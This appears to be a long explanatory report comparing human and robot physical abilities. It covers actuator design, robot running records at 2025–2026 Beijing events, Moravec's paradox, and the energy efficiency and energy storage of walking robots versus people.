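# Which physical human advantages over robots are likely to persist, and for how long

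## What counts as a physical advantage over robots?

People have a physical advantage over robots wherever a human body can do useful work that robots either can't do or can do only at a higher price. These advantages have become fewer. Machines have long been able to lift more than people, and recently they have become able to outrun them too. People are still better at handling unfamiliar objects, can work a whole day on a few meals, and heal when they get hurt. How long each of these advantages lasts depends on what keeps robots from matching it.

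### Inside a robot

The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) defines a robot as an engineered object that can sense itself or its surroundings and can act physically on them. Cameras stand in for eyes, pressure-sensitive pads for skin, and inertial units, which measure tilt and acceleration, for the balance organs of the inner ear. The onboard computer and its software, together called the controller, turn the sensor readings into commands for the joints. A robot powered by a cable can run indefinitely but must stay near a socket, while a battery usually lets it move freely for a few hours.

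The commands go to actuators, the parts that move the joints. In most robots, an actuator is an electric motor with a precision gearbox called a reducer. The motor spins fast but produces little turning force, so the reducer trades speed for force. A typical humanoid contains 20 to 40 reducers, according to Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Actuators make up 40% to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to The Next Web's *The hardest problem in physical AI may be the magnet*.

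Higher gear ratios make a joint stronger, but they also raise the inertia that anything pushing back on the limb must overcome. The motor's contribution to that inertia grows with the square of the gear ratio (Sunbeam, 2025, *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids*), so it is multiplied by 100 at a ratio of 10:1 and by 10,000 at 100:1. Friction rises as well. The joint is therefore slow to yield when it bumps into a person or a door frame.

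Sunbeam therefore questions claims of "human-level" strength based on a peak figure. During a walking step, the human ankle does most of its work over a narrow range of angles, while turning at 8 to 12 radians per second. A robot ankle does not match that by producing enormous force at a standstill. Sunbeam's test requires the robot to match human force and power at the same angle and speed, and to do so for long enough without overheating.

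Robots also differ in overall shape, which settles much of what they can do. Denain and Rivière estimate production in 2025 as follows:

| Type | Build | Output in 2025 | Main use today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Jointed arm, usually on a fixed base | about 570,000 | Electronics and car factories |
| Wheeled robot | Body on wheels | about 33 million | Mostly vacuum cleaning |
| Four-legged robot | Body on four legs, sometimes with an arm | about 81,000 | Inspection, security, surveillance |
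| Humanoid robot | Torso, arms and usually two legs | about 16,000 | Research and marketing |

Industrial robots are well established, with five million in service in factories in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They usually depend on parts arriving in the same place every time. Wheeled robots work well on flat floors but not on stairs, whereas legged robots can choose footholds and step across gaps. The argument for humanoids is that doors, tools and shelves already suit human bodies, so a robot with the same layout should be able to use them without modifications. This advantage is still mostly unproven, and Denain and Rivière judge that most of today's humanoids cannot do much useful work.

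### Three dates that people confuse

Someone who asks when robots will "catch up" may have any of three dates in mind, and decades can separate them.

The capability date is when a robot can do the task at all. This date is hard to determine, since a robot that folds one shirt in a video may not be able to fold whatever comes out of the dryer. Cost parity comes when a robot does a given amount of work as cheaply as a person. Humanoids sold for as much as $200,000 on average in 2024, by the Stanford review's figures, so a capable humanoid could still cost more than a worker on an ordinary wage. The deployment date is when enough robots are in use to change wages, output or people's plans. Billions of people do physical work, so even if a perfect and affordable humanoid appeared tomorrow, a year's production at last year's level of 16,000 would replace almost none of them.

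Technology that works can still take a long time to deploy. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Arvind Narayanan, a faculty associate at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, notes that electric power took 40 years to displace steam in factories and that the driverless-car company Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. A young plumber choosing a career needs to know when robots will be deployed, but roboticists, when asked, tend to estimate when robots will be able to do the work.

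### Why a gap stays open

Four different things can keep robots behind, and they do not last equally long.

Physical limits may be the longest-lasting of the four, but also the easiest to work around. In *Why can animals outrun robots?* (2024), the roboticist Sam Burden considers a machine that has to travel as far as possible on the energy it carries. It would go nearly a hundred times further on an animal's metabolism than on batteries, and about ten times further than on petrol. Better software would barely narrow that gap. Closing it would require a different energy source, which could take a very long time. Yet Burden adds that the advantage disappears once there are sockets or petrol stations along the route.

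It is harder to predict how long an advantage will last when it depends on an unsolved engineering problem. A robot hand as good as a human one is physically possible, since human hands exist, but nobody knows how to build one. The missing idea may come next year or in thirty years, so confident forecasts that it will come soon, or that it won't, deserve the most suspicion here.

Missing training data is, in theory, a more tractable problem. Many robots now learn their movements from recorded examples, and the largest collections are tiny compared with the text used to train language models. If a lack of data is the only problem, the gap should narrow about as fast as companies can pay for recordings. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey of what robot learning could borrow from the brain, disputes that it is the only problem. A seven-year-old can open drawers and catch toys after seven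 years in a single body, while control programs trained on more than a million recorded movements still fail at such simple tasks. If the survey is right, part of the gap comes from unsolved engineering problems, and more recordings alone will not close it.

Lower cost is usually a worker's weakest protection against replacement by robots. Denain and Rivière report that Chinese manufacturers have cut the price of four-legged robots by more than 90% relative to the American firm Boston Dynamics, and that an entry-level model now sells for about $1,600. A worker whose only advantage is being cheaper than the machine could lose it within a few years of mass production.

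Real gaps exist for a mix of these reasons. A humanoid that stops after two hours is limited partly by battery physics, but a cheaper second robot could cover the shift while the first charges.

### Better parts, worse wholes

The broadest comparison of robots with people is *Do robots outperform humans in human-centered domains?* (2023), a review from the Swiss university ETH Zurich. It covers 27 legged robots, none newer than 2021, that could in principle work where people live. Each had to be slim enough to fit through a doorway, tall enough to reach a table, strong enough to open a door and quiet enough for indoor use. Boston Dynamics' Atlas and Honda's Asimo qualified, as did several four-legged machines. The review compares them with a "reference man" in his twenties who weighs 70 kg, is 170 cm tall, and can walk for about eight hours or run for about one before he needs food or rest.

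Comparing raw performance would mean little, because an engineer can always make a robot stronger by making it bigger. The review therefore adjusts each performance for mass, size, power or operating time. The reference man walks at 1.4 metres per second, so when speed is divided by mass, a robot of half his weight matches him at 0.7 metres per second. Longer operating time is better, so the review multiplies speed by hours, which gives the distance covered before stopping. For the reference man, this is about 40 km. For Digit, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, the review's figures give about 16 km, assuming top speed for the full three hours of a light-duty charge. The review also compares cost of transport, which is the energy used to move a body divided by the product of its weight and the distance travelled.

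Individual robot parts compare very well with human ones. Electric motors turn up to 96% of their input into motion, compared with 40% for a biceps. They deliver around 312 watts per kilogram, while the biceps sustains 50 and peaks between 100 and 400. Artificial pressure sensors locate a touch to within 0.1 mm, compared with 1.8 mm for a fingertip. Carbon and titanium are stiffer than bone and harder to break.

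Whole robots did worse. None beat a person's walking speed once operating time or cost of transport was taken into account. A simplified human skeleton has 155 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, and even the most advanced humanoids had only about a third as many. They were also far behind people with soft materials and moving objects. The overall conclusion was that no humanoid could compete with the dexterity and versatility of human movement.

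Robvot bodies fall short of human ones despite having parts that appear better, and differences in how the parts are measured explain some of this. The figures for motors leave out the battery, gearbox and cooling, while those for muscle already include its fuel. The paper notes this and adds that most publications never report the weight of the extra equipment. The parts' advantage is therefore smaller than it appears. But measurement can't explain everything, because robots connected by cable to heavy equipment off board were also less versatile than humans.

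The rest seems to lie in fitting everything into one body. Cassie, a two-legged robot without torso, arms or head, weighed 31 kg and walked at up to 2.1 metres per second. Its successor, Digit, has a trunk and arms and can do far more, but it weighs over 10 kg more and its top speed fell to 1.5 metres per second. Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024), in *Why animals can outrun robots*, reached much the same conclusion from a separate comparison of running animals and machines. They looked at power, frame, actuation, sensing and control, found that engineered parts mostly match or exceed the biological ones, and attributed the animals' lead to how the parts work together. Of the four reasons, this falls under unsolved engineering.

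Both reviews are best read as a baseline that is now out of date. Robots have since overtaken people in running speed, and whole robot limbs are catching up with human ones. In *RAIPAL*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) at the South Korean university KAIST set force and speed targets for a robot arm based on measurements of men somewhat stronger and faster than average. Their 8.9 kg arm beat every target except one wrist force, which it missed by less than half a newton. It held 20 kg for a minute, and its tip reached 20.6 metres per second. According to the team's heat analysis, it can also hold most loads for longer than a person can. The arm achieves, in one limb, the sort of combination that the ETH researchers found missing. However, it ends at the wrist, and the work did not cover the hand.

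### Moravec's paradox

Machines' tendency to do well at tasks people find hard and poorly at tasks people find easy is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. He wrote in his 1988 book *Mind Children* that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. He argued that reasoning only seems difficult because people have practised abstract thought for less than 100,000 years, whereas evolution has had perhaps a billion years to perfect seeing and moving in animals.

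Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, refined the argument in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). The human genome holds around 400 megabytes, far too little to specify the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections, so evolution must have tuned the brain's layout and way of learning instead of storing skills directly. That tuning should be best for abilities that are both ancient and vital to survival. Such abilities also vary little between people, which is why they look easy. Nearly everyone can pick up a cup, whereas the best mathematicians are many times more productive than typical ones. Erdil therefore expected AI to take over much of mathematics, research and programming before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

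His ordering has held up so far. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (April 2026), a paper on links between neuroscience and AI, notes that AI systems write software and pass medical licensing exams, while the most capable robot in a typical home is a vacuum cleaner that regularly needs human help.

Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. Nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks, and he suspects it survives because of which tasks researchers choose to study. Tic-tac-toe is easy for people and computers alike, and predicting share prices is hard for both, so neither gets much attention. Leaving out enough tasks of those two kinds will make it seem that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. As evidence against the paradox, he also cites recognising objects in pictures, once a standard example of what machines could not do. Deep learning, the training of many-layered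 neural networks, transformed it around 2012, and most of the ideas behind that breakthrough existed before Moravec's book came out.

Narayanan makes the stronger case on whether the paradox is a law. Erdil calls his own picture speculative, and one successful forecast over two years is weak evidence for a principle about all tasks. The paradox describes fairly well which abilities machines acquired late, but it doesn't explain why manual skill should stay out of their reach. Machine vision also lagged before it improved.

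### Choosing the right rival

Most of these comparisons are between a person and a machine with roughly the same body, but employers have no reason to limit themselves to such machines. The Stanford review notes that other kinds of robot handle materials and do repetitive assembly more effectively than humanoids, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Manufacturing of the Future Won't Be Human-Shaped* makes a similar case for factories, where industrial robots already weld, drill, fasten and move heavy parts. The da Vinci surgical robot, which a surgeon steers, works to an accuracy of about 1 mm, comparable with a surgeon's own hand. The ETH paper excluded it because it weighs 545 kg and stands on a fixed base, but a hospital would not rule it out for those reasons.

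The workplace can change as well. Dishwashers automated the washing-up without human-like hands, by spraying water inside a box that people load. The ETH paper suggests that quite small changes to human surroundings might let a humanoid work faster and more accurately than a person. According to the paper, robots will probably need something close to human versatility for work in places that have to stay as they are, such as care for old people at home, indoor building work and household chores.

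## Which physical advantages have humans already lost?

Machines that look nothing like people surpassed them in strength, precision and repetition decades ago. General Motors put the first industrial robot, the Unimate, to work in a New Jersey plant in 1961, where it handled hot metal castings. The largest robot arms now lift more than two tonnes. Small assembly arms can return to the same point to within a few hundredths of a millimetre, and they stay just as steady through a whole shift.

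That precision is only repeatability, meaning how closely an arm returns to a position it has already visited. A highly repeatable arm with no camera will still miss a bolt that has rolled two centimetres to the left. Factories therefore pay for trays, clamps and feeders that present every part in the same place, and people kept much of the work where things move around. Until very recently, people also kept any work that needed fast, steady legs.

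### Running, from 2025 to 2026

In April 2025, a technology district in Beijing held a half-marathon for people and humanoid robots. Twenty-one robots started and only six finished, Mukherjee (2026) recalls in *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans*. According to Wang's *Humanoid robots*, the fastest took two hours and 40 minutes, a time many amateur joggers would beat. Operators had to guide the robots the whole way.

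A year later, Lightning, a humanoid from the Chinese smartphone maker Honor, finished in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, faster than the human record of 57:20. Lightning steered itself around a course with sharp turns and gradients of up to 8%, and nearly 40% of the robots could run without remote control, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). A second Lightning, under remote control, finished in 48:19, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026), but the rules multiplied remote-controlled times by 1.2, so its adjusted time was about 58 minutes.

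Humanoid robots beat the human records for 100 and 400 metres in August 2026, at the second World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. Tiangong Ultra, built by the Beijing company X-Humanoid, ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds on the opening day, 8.86 in a semifinal and 8.64 in the final, according to KSL's *Exclusive-After outrunning Bolt, China's robot champion races towards real-world work* (2026). Usain Bolt's record is 9.58. All four robots in the large-size 400-metre final beat the human record, the slowest by almost three seconds, based on the times in Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026).

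| Distance | Fastest robot, 2025 events | Fastest robot, 2026 events | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6 min 34 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s |
| Half-marathon (self-steering in 2026) | about 2 h 40 min | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

Sources disagree on the best robot time for the 100 metres in 2025. AsiaOne's *Chinese robot beats Usain Bolt's 100m world record at Beijing games* (2026) gives 21.50 seconds, whereas Global Times' *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) gives "over 12 seconds". The slower time is more consistent with the 2025 400-metre race, whose winner averaged 22 seconds per 100 metres.

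The robots' lead is widest at 1,500 metres. The average speed of the human record is about 30% lower over 1,500 metres than over 100 metres, because muscles tire, while Tiangong Ultra's was less than 10% lower. Robots slow down over longer distances, where heat and battery charge start to matter. Lightning averaged about 7 metres per second in the half-marathon, compared with more than 10 for Tiangong Ultra over 1,500 metres.

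Tiangong Ultra also cleared 2.88 metres in the high jump, above the human record of 2.45 metres, as Popa (2026) reports in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*. This comparison is looser than the others. The robot jumped from a standstill in a demonstration, according to Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026), while the human record-holder, Javier Sotomayor, had a run-up.

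### What made the robots faster

Some of the gain came from longer legs, which move the foot faster when the hip turns at the same rate. Honor lengthened Lightning's legs from 95 to 105 centimetres between the half-marathon and the Games, which adds about 10% to the foot's speed if the hip can keep up. But a longer leg also needs a stronger actuator, because it is a longer lever working against the hip. Lightning's joints reach a peak turning force of 400 newton-metres, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技, in *荣耀晒闪电机器人最新战报* (2026). That is roughly enough to hold up 40 kilograms at the end of a one-metre bar.

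Doubling a motor's turning force produces about four times the heat, because the force rises in proportion to the current through the windings, while the heat rises with the square of the current. A robot that can't shed this heat has to slow down to protect its motors. According to China Today, some half-marathon teams cooled their robots by pumping liquid through them, which lowered the temperature of the main joints from 70–80°C to around 60°C. Teams also cut battery changes to under ten seconds, without restarting the robot.

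X-Humanoid's engineers told Yicai that they had fitted Tiangong Ultra with more powerful motors, better cooling and a lighter, more streamlined body (Yicai Global, *Androids Shatter Human Records at Second Humanoid Robots Olympics in Beijing*, 2026).

Tiangong Ultra's run looks little like Bolt's. The robot appears to take more than 50 steps over 100 metres, while Bolt took 41, according to AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026). It starts upright, without blocks, and in its 9.39-second run it stood still for almost a second after the signal. The sport scientist Iain Hunter estimates that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark nearly two seconds ahead of it. The robot made up this gap over the remaining 95 metres, partly because it didn't slow down at the end as even the best sprinters do.

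Much of the difference in style comes from how the robots learned to run. Engineers build a digital copy of the robot and give it a control program, called a policy, which reads the joint angles and the tilt of the body and sends commands to the motors many times a second. At first the copy falls over. In a process called reinforcement learning, a scoring rule adds points for moving forward and subtracts them for falling or wasting energy, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise the score. Engineers can train thousands of copies at once, faster than real time, without damaging a physical robot.

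X-Humanoid's smaller robot, Omni, won its 400-metre final in 45.66 seconds with a gait its designers had not planned. They began with a human-style arm swing, the motion-control engineer Han Gang explains in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026). Training in simulation led instead to a gait with the arms held high in front of the face. Swinging them quickly would have overheated the shoulder joints and used too much energy for the robot to sustain the full 400 metres.

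Simulation also let the team prepare several gaits in advance. Tiangong Ultra arrived at the Games with three, one well tested and two that were faster in theory, and it used a different program in each of its 100-metre races. Its time fell from 9.39 to 8.64 seconds in four days.

### Why simulation worked for legs first

Running is unusually well suited to training in simulation. The engineers designed the robot, so they know the mass of every part and the strength of every motor. The ground is hard and close to flat, and only the feet touch it. When engineers are unsure of a value, such as the floor's grip, they can vary it at random during training until the policy copes with the whole range. If a foot lands slightly wrong, the robot can usually correct the error with its next step, a fraction of a second later. A run is also easy to score automatically.

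Folding a towel differs from running on almost every count. Nobody has a design file for the towel, so developers have to give the simulator its shape, weight, stiffness and friction, then do the same for an endless variety of other household objects. Fingers touch an object at many points, and each can stick or slip. A slight error in the simulated friction can decide whether a glass stays in the hand, and a robot can't recover a dropped glass the way a runner can correct a bad step with the next one. The robot also has to see what it is holding, whereas a running robot can keep its balance using mostly its joint and tilt sensors. A training score for "neatly folded" is also much harder to compute than one for metres per second.

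A policy that handles simulated objects well may still fail on real ones. This is one reason companies spend so much on recording people and robots doing real tasks, and one reason robots still fail so often at unfamiliar tasks. But rigid objects of known shape are much easier to simulate than cloth or food, and simulators are improving. If they became good enough at simulating messy contact, handling could start to improve the way running did. A forecaster who expects that soon should expect the human lead in manual work to be short-lived.

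### How much the records prove

There are good reasons to discount the races. The winners were built for racing, and an investor at the Games told Yicai that robots built and tuned for a competition tend to do better there than their real-world ability would suggest. The robots also had a great deal of help. SlashGear's *A Humanoid Robot Raced In The Beijing Half Marathon* quotes Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who objected that the half-marathon course was "all pre-mapped" and asked how many support staff and vehicles had followed the robots. Staff did follow in vehicles, in case batteries ran low or overheated. A human runner carries all the necessary fuel from the start, although a four-legged robot has completed a full marathon on a single charge.

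The sprinting robots also had trouble stopping. Tiangong Ultra weighs 75 kilograms and can exceed 17 metres per second. If it slowed from that speed by 5 metres per second every second, it would need about 29 metres to stop. The organisers had provided a short run-off area with a crash mat at the end. *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive* (Randolph, 2026) reports that most of the robots in the opening day's 100 metres hit the padded wall and one caught fire. *Programmed to win, built to push the limits* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that some robots left on stretchers after the final.

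Speed is no use to an employer if the robot can't stop safely. It is hard to tell how much of the robot's trouble stopping comes from technical limits and how much from teams not working on it. The race is timed only to the finish line, so teams had little reason to add weight or spend training time to improve braking. But Jack Guo, who leads the robot's development, calls braking a major challenge and thinks future versions may need to be lighter and run in a safer posture.

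Brooks argues more generally that people infer too much from a robot's performance. A person who runs 100 metres in under ten seconds can also climb stairs, open a door and step around a child, so spectators assume the robot can too. "And that's a mistake people make," he told *Scientific American*, as quoted by Randolph. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, is more positive about the sprint. *A Beijing track robot crossed the 100 meter line in 8.86 seconds* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he calls it a significant milestone because of what it takes to make a two-legged machine run that fast. For him, the harder questions are whether a robot can stop safely, notice an unexpected obstacle, recover from a mistake and carry on working.

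The best reply to the sceptics is that robots are improving quickly. In about a year, the best robot times fell by more than half at every distance in the table. The robots also became more independent. In 2025 many operators ran alongside their machines, and some got knocked over; in 2026 the rules required full autonomy after the start command in all but two obstacle races. So what robots can't do this summer may be a poor guide to what they can't do next summer. Randolph, who makes fun of the crashes, also notes that one humanoid played tennis against a person, and no team can map the path of an opponent's shot beforehand.

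Running animals kept their lead over robots in raw speed for only about two years after Burden and colleagues wrote about it in 2024. They traced the lead to how well animals' parts work together, which sounds like a problem that could take decades to solve. Similar gaps in walking, climbing and carrying may not last either. The robot Omni has already climbed from the first floor to the 17th in an internal test at X-Humanoid's headquarters.

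The argument from running is much weaker when applied to hands. Running improved so fast because many teams were trying to improve a single number, could practise cheaply in simulation and had started from a very low base. Handling has also attracted teams and money, but it can't yet be practised both cheaply and realistically. The robots in the races ran with spare batteries and a support crew, so the results don't overturn the ETH review's finding that people came out ahead once energy use and working time were counted.

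Running speed was also worth little in wages, because few people earn their living by running fast and motorcycles were already faster. Legs matter at work because they can reach places that wheels can't, but a robot also has to do something useful once it gets there. Guo now wants to turn "high performance into high reliability and high usability", and he expects the AI for complex independent tasks to take longer to develop than a dependable body. Another of his company's robots has been lifting boxes of 8 to 12 kilograms onto shelves at an engine factory in Beijing. The factory describes this work as an early-stage exploration.

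## How much less energy does a human body need?

A walking person uses roughly a fifth to a third as much energy per kilogram per metre as researchers recently measured in a walking humanoid robot. Engineers could close much of that gap, and one four-legged robot already uses less energy per kilogram per metre than a human runner. People have a much larger advantage in how much energy they can carry. The fastest robot in the 2025 Beijing half-marathon stopped three times for fresh batteries, according to Stuff (2025), while many amateur runners cover the same distance having eaten only breakfast.

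### Cost of transport

Cost of transport is energy divided by weight times distance. Dividing both the energy and the distance by the time taken gives a version that needs only power and speed:

cost of transport = P / (m × g × v)

Here P is power in watts, m is mass in kilograms, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 metres per second squared) and v is speed in metres per second. The units cancel, so the same scale works for a person and a 10 kg machine.

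Physiologists calculate a walker's power use from how much oxygen the person consumes. A 70 kg adult walking at 1.4 metres per second typically uses around 300 watts, about 80 of which the body would use even lying still. Dividing the 300 watts by the person's weight times speed (70 × 9.81 × 1.4, or 961 watts) gives a cost of transport of about 0.31. The figure for running is slightly higher. *RAIBO2* (Lee, Youm and colleagues, 2025) compares its four-legged robot with a human figure of 0.37, which would mean 356 watts at the same walking pace.

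Published figures for robot energy use are either total or mechanical. A total figure counts all the energy that leaves the battery, including heat lost in the motors and power for the computer, while a mechanical figure counts only the work done at the joints. Mistaking a mechanical figure for a total can make a robot look two to four times as efficient as it is. The human figure of 0.31 is a total, since it includes the energy used by the heart and brain and the heat lost in the muscles.

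In *X2-N*, Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds on a 31 kg, 1.3-metre-tall humanoid. They read the current and voltage at the battery while the robot walked back and forth across a laboratory. Its total cost of transport was between 1.0 and 1.7, depending on the speed setting. When set to walk at 1 metre per second, it drew 173 watts, but its energy use per metre implies that it moved at only about a third of that speed. If it had reached the set speed on the same power, its cost of transport would have been about 0.57, still nearly double a person's.

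X2-N can also turn its feet into wheels. Rolling on straight legs, it had a total cost of transport (energy used per unit of weight and distance) of only 0.32, about the same as a person walking. An employer with a flat floor can therefore avoid most of the energy penalty by buying robots with wheels instead of legs.

*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a mechanical cost of transport (energy used per unit of weight and distance) of 0.44 to 0.58 for the G1, a small humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, when walking forward. This counts only mechanical work, which makes the G1 look closer to human efficiency than it is. When another robot, X2-N, walked, between 28% and 54% of the battery's power reached the joints as mechanical work. If the G1 is similar, its total cost of transport is between about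 0.8 and 2.

The most energy-efficient walking robots lack most other abilities. *Design and control of Ranger* (Bhounsule, Cortell and Ruina, 2012) reports that Ranger, a knee-less experimental robot from Cornell University, reached a total cost of transport (energy used divided by weight times distance) of 0.19 in one trial. In another, it walked 65 km in 31 hours on a single charge. It weighed about 10 kg and used 16 watts on average. But it needed a smooth track, and Burden and colleagues note that a small rock could have made it fall.

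| Walker or runner | Cost of transport | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranger, best trial | 0.19 | Total |
| RAIBO2, four-legged, over a marathon | 0.25 | Total |
| Person | 0.31 to 0.37 | Total |
| X2-N on wheels, best result | 0.32 | Total |
| MIT Cheetah, four-legged, at 6 m/s | 0.50 | Total |
| X2-N on foot | 1.0 to 1.7 | Total |
| X2-N on foot | 0.28 to 0.90 | Mechanical only |
| Unitree G1 on foot | 0.44 to 0.58 | Mechanical only |

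### Why walking costs a body so little

Muscle wastes much more of its energy than an electric motor does, so the body's lower energy use comes mainly from needing to do less mechanical work.

Tendons help reduce the energy humans use to walk. As the body passes over the planted foot, the Achilles tendon stretches, then springs back when the foot pushes off. Because the tendon provides much of the movement, the calf muscle can stay at nearly the same length, which uses less energy than shortening under load. The other leg swings forward largely like a pendulum, and its knee bends with little muscular effort. The standing leg is almost straight, so bone carries most of the weight.

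Many humanoids walk with their knees bent, which makes balancing easier but leaves the motors holding up the body at every moment. Motors are highly efficient only when they spin fast under a suitable load. A motor holding a bent knee in place draws current but does no mechanical work, so its efficiency is zero. The robot X2-N gives a rough idea of how much extra power bent knees require. Rolling on its wheels at the slowest setting, it averaged 111 watts with bent knees and 94 with straight ones.

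Choosing a gear ratio involves another compromise, because a higher ratio reduces the current needed to hold the robot up but adds inertia to the swinging leg. In *The Secret to Marathon-Winning Humanoid Robots*, the roboticist Avik De (2026) modelled the legs of Lightning, the half-marathon winner, and found that the best ratio was about 45:1 for running at its race pace but 30:1 for walking. With the walking gears, each knee motor would have given off more than 300 watts of heat during the race, compared with about 150 with the running gears. A robot geared for racing also wastes power when it walks around a warehouse.

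De also estimates that Lightning needed only about 400 watts in total, which is probably too low. Even if the robot weighed just 40 kg, 400 watts at 7 metres per second would mean a cost of transport of 0.15, lower than Ranger's.

Malhotra, Chong and colleagues (2025) found in *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* that human muscles were on average 3.3 times as efficient as robot actuators across four kinds of movement. However, both the person and the robot were computer models, and the team calculated their energy use differently. They subtracted the energy that the human muscles absorbed from the energy the muscles supplied, but for the robot they added the two together. The real difference could therefore be much smaller.

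### Teaching a robot to walk downhill on the flat

A pair of legs with the right proportions can walk down a gentle slope without a motor. Gravity replaces the energy lost at each footfall, and the legs swing by themselves. Ranger's designers built the robot around this principle, called passive dynamic walking. Choi and colleagues tried to get some of the benefit on an ordinary G1 by changing only its training.

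The team trained the control program in simulation. Early on, they tilted gravity forward by up to five degrees, so that level ground acted like a downhill slope, and deducted points whenever the motors added energy to the gait. They then gradually removed the tilt and the penalty, and the program finished training under normal gravity.

In simulation, the resulting gait needed 7% to 15% less joint energy than one from standard training, with the biggest saving at the highest speed. The tilt had to be small and temporary. Some training runs failed at eight degrees, and in a separate test, a tilt that stayed on throughout doubled the energy needed to walk at 2 metres per second.

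The results on the real robot were more mixed. The method cut the energy needed to walk forward by 16%, from 0.521 to 0.436, when the team combined it with a second technique that rewards the robot for moving like recorded people. Without that technique the saving was 4.5%, within the normal variation between trials, and neither version appreciably reduced the energy needed to walk backwards. The test was small, with 258 metres of walking in total and one trained program for each version. These figures cover only mechanical energy. The saving at the battery was probably less than 16%, because the computer draws the same power however well the legs move.

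The robot's ankles remained the part least like a human's. The human ankle supplies 40% to 50% of the energy that the leg joints add during walking, while the simulated G1's ankle supplied about 5%, or 11% with the human recordings. A better gait can't make up for the lack of an Achilles tendon, but engineers could add a spring.

Robots can also waste energy by imitating people. *Beyond Human-Derived Motion* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for an adult-sized Unitree humanoid to stack a block. The robot's arms did 247 joules of work when it copied a construction worker's movements, but only 59 joules when it used movements designed for its own joints, which also took half the time. Each method was tried only three times, and the second had the robot hold a partial squat without measuring the energy the leg motors used. Still, part of robots' current inefficiency may come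 from having them move like people when their bodies work differently.

### A marathon on one charge

RAIBO2, a four-legged robot from KAIST, is the best evidence that legged robots need not waste energy. It completed a marathon in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds without recharging, on a course with slopes of up to 18 degrees. It used 1,280 watt-hours, an average of just under 300 watts, and its total cost of transport was 0.25. Lee and colleagues calculate that it could travel 67 km with its largest battery.

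They did this by tracing where the robot's power went. When a robot moves at a steady speed on level ground, all the energy it uses is eventually lost. At 3 metres per second, RAIBO2 lost about 122 of its 300 watts in the motors, nearly all of it as heat in the copper windings. The circuits that drive the motors took another 81 watts. Gear friction, footfalls and slipping feet accounted for 68, and the computer, sensors and power supply for the remaining 29.

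The team worked on all of these losses at once, because reducing one often increases another. Higher gear ratios, for example, reduce the heat in the motors but make the foot hit the ground harder. RAIBO2 has light legs, low gear ratios and low-resistance circuits, and its training rewarded soft footsteps. Krywko reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* that the team used the weight it saved for a bigger battery, and that the robot recovers some energy going downhill.

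Most of these improvements could be carried over to humanoids, but matching the record with a humanoid would be harder. RAIBO2 has no arms or hands to carry, and four legs make balance easier. It also did very little computing. The engineer Katie Byl told Krywko that it was "basically running blind." It had a camera but no software to interpret the road, so a person steered it by remote control.

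### The brain's 20 watts

The human figures already include the brain, which uses about 20 watts to handle vision, balance, planning and everything else a worker needs to understand a building site.

Robots that do comparable processing onboard need more power than a human brain. The Chinese humanoid maker UBTech gives its new Walker S3 an onboard computer rated at 2,070 trillion operations per second, according to TechNode's *UBTech unveils Walker S3 humanoid with eight-hour battery life* (2026). Nvidia quotes the same figure for its Jetson Thor robot computer, which draws between 40 and 130 watts depending on its workload. That is two to six times the power a brain uses, and the robot still understands its surroundings much less well than a person does.

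Because RAIBO2 uses so little energy, an extra 100 watts of computing would raise its cost of transport from 0.25 to about 0.33 and cut its range from 67 km to 50 km. Its lead over a human runner would nearly disappear. Lee told Krywko that the team is working on smaller networks and sensors for this reason.

Computing matters even more for a robot that mostly stands at a bench, because it spends most of its energy running its electronics rather than moving. In the block-stacking test, the arms averaged only 5 to 10 watts of mechanical power. X2-N, a smaller machine, draws 74 watts while standing still to run its computer, communications and motor circuits.

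A robot's computing can also happen in a data centre. A single Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, can draw 700 watts, 35 times as much as a human brain, though several robots may share it. That power doesn't come from the robot's battery, so the robot can work longer on a charge even while total energy use increases. But it then depends on a fast, reliable connection. It still has to control its balance with its own computer, because a fall takes less than a second and a delayed command would arrive too late to prevent it.

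### Fat against lithium

The body's energy storage is much harder for robots to match than its low energy use. Burden and colleagues estimate that animal fat holds about 50 times as much useful energy per kilogram as a robot's batteries. But muscle converts only about 30% of the energy it gets into movement, while a good motor converts up to 90%, which reduces the advantage to about 17 times. In practice, the advantage is between 17 and 50 times, because motors in real legs seldom reach peak efficiency.

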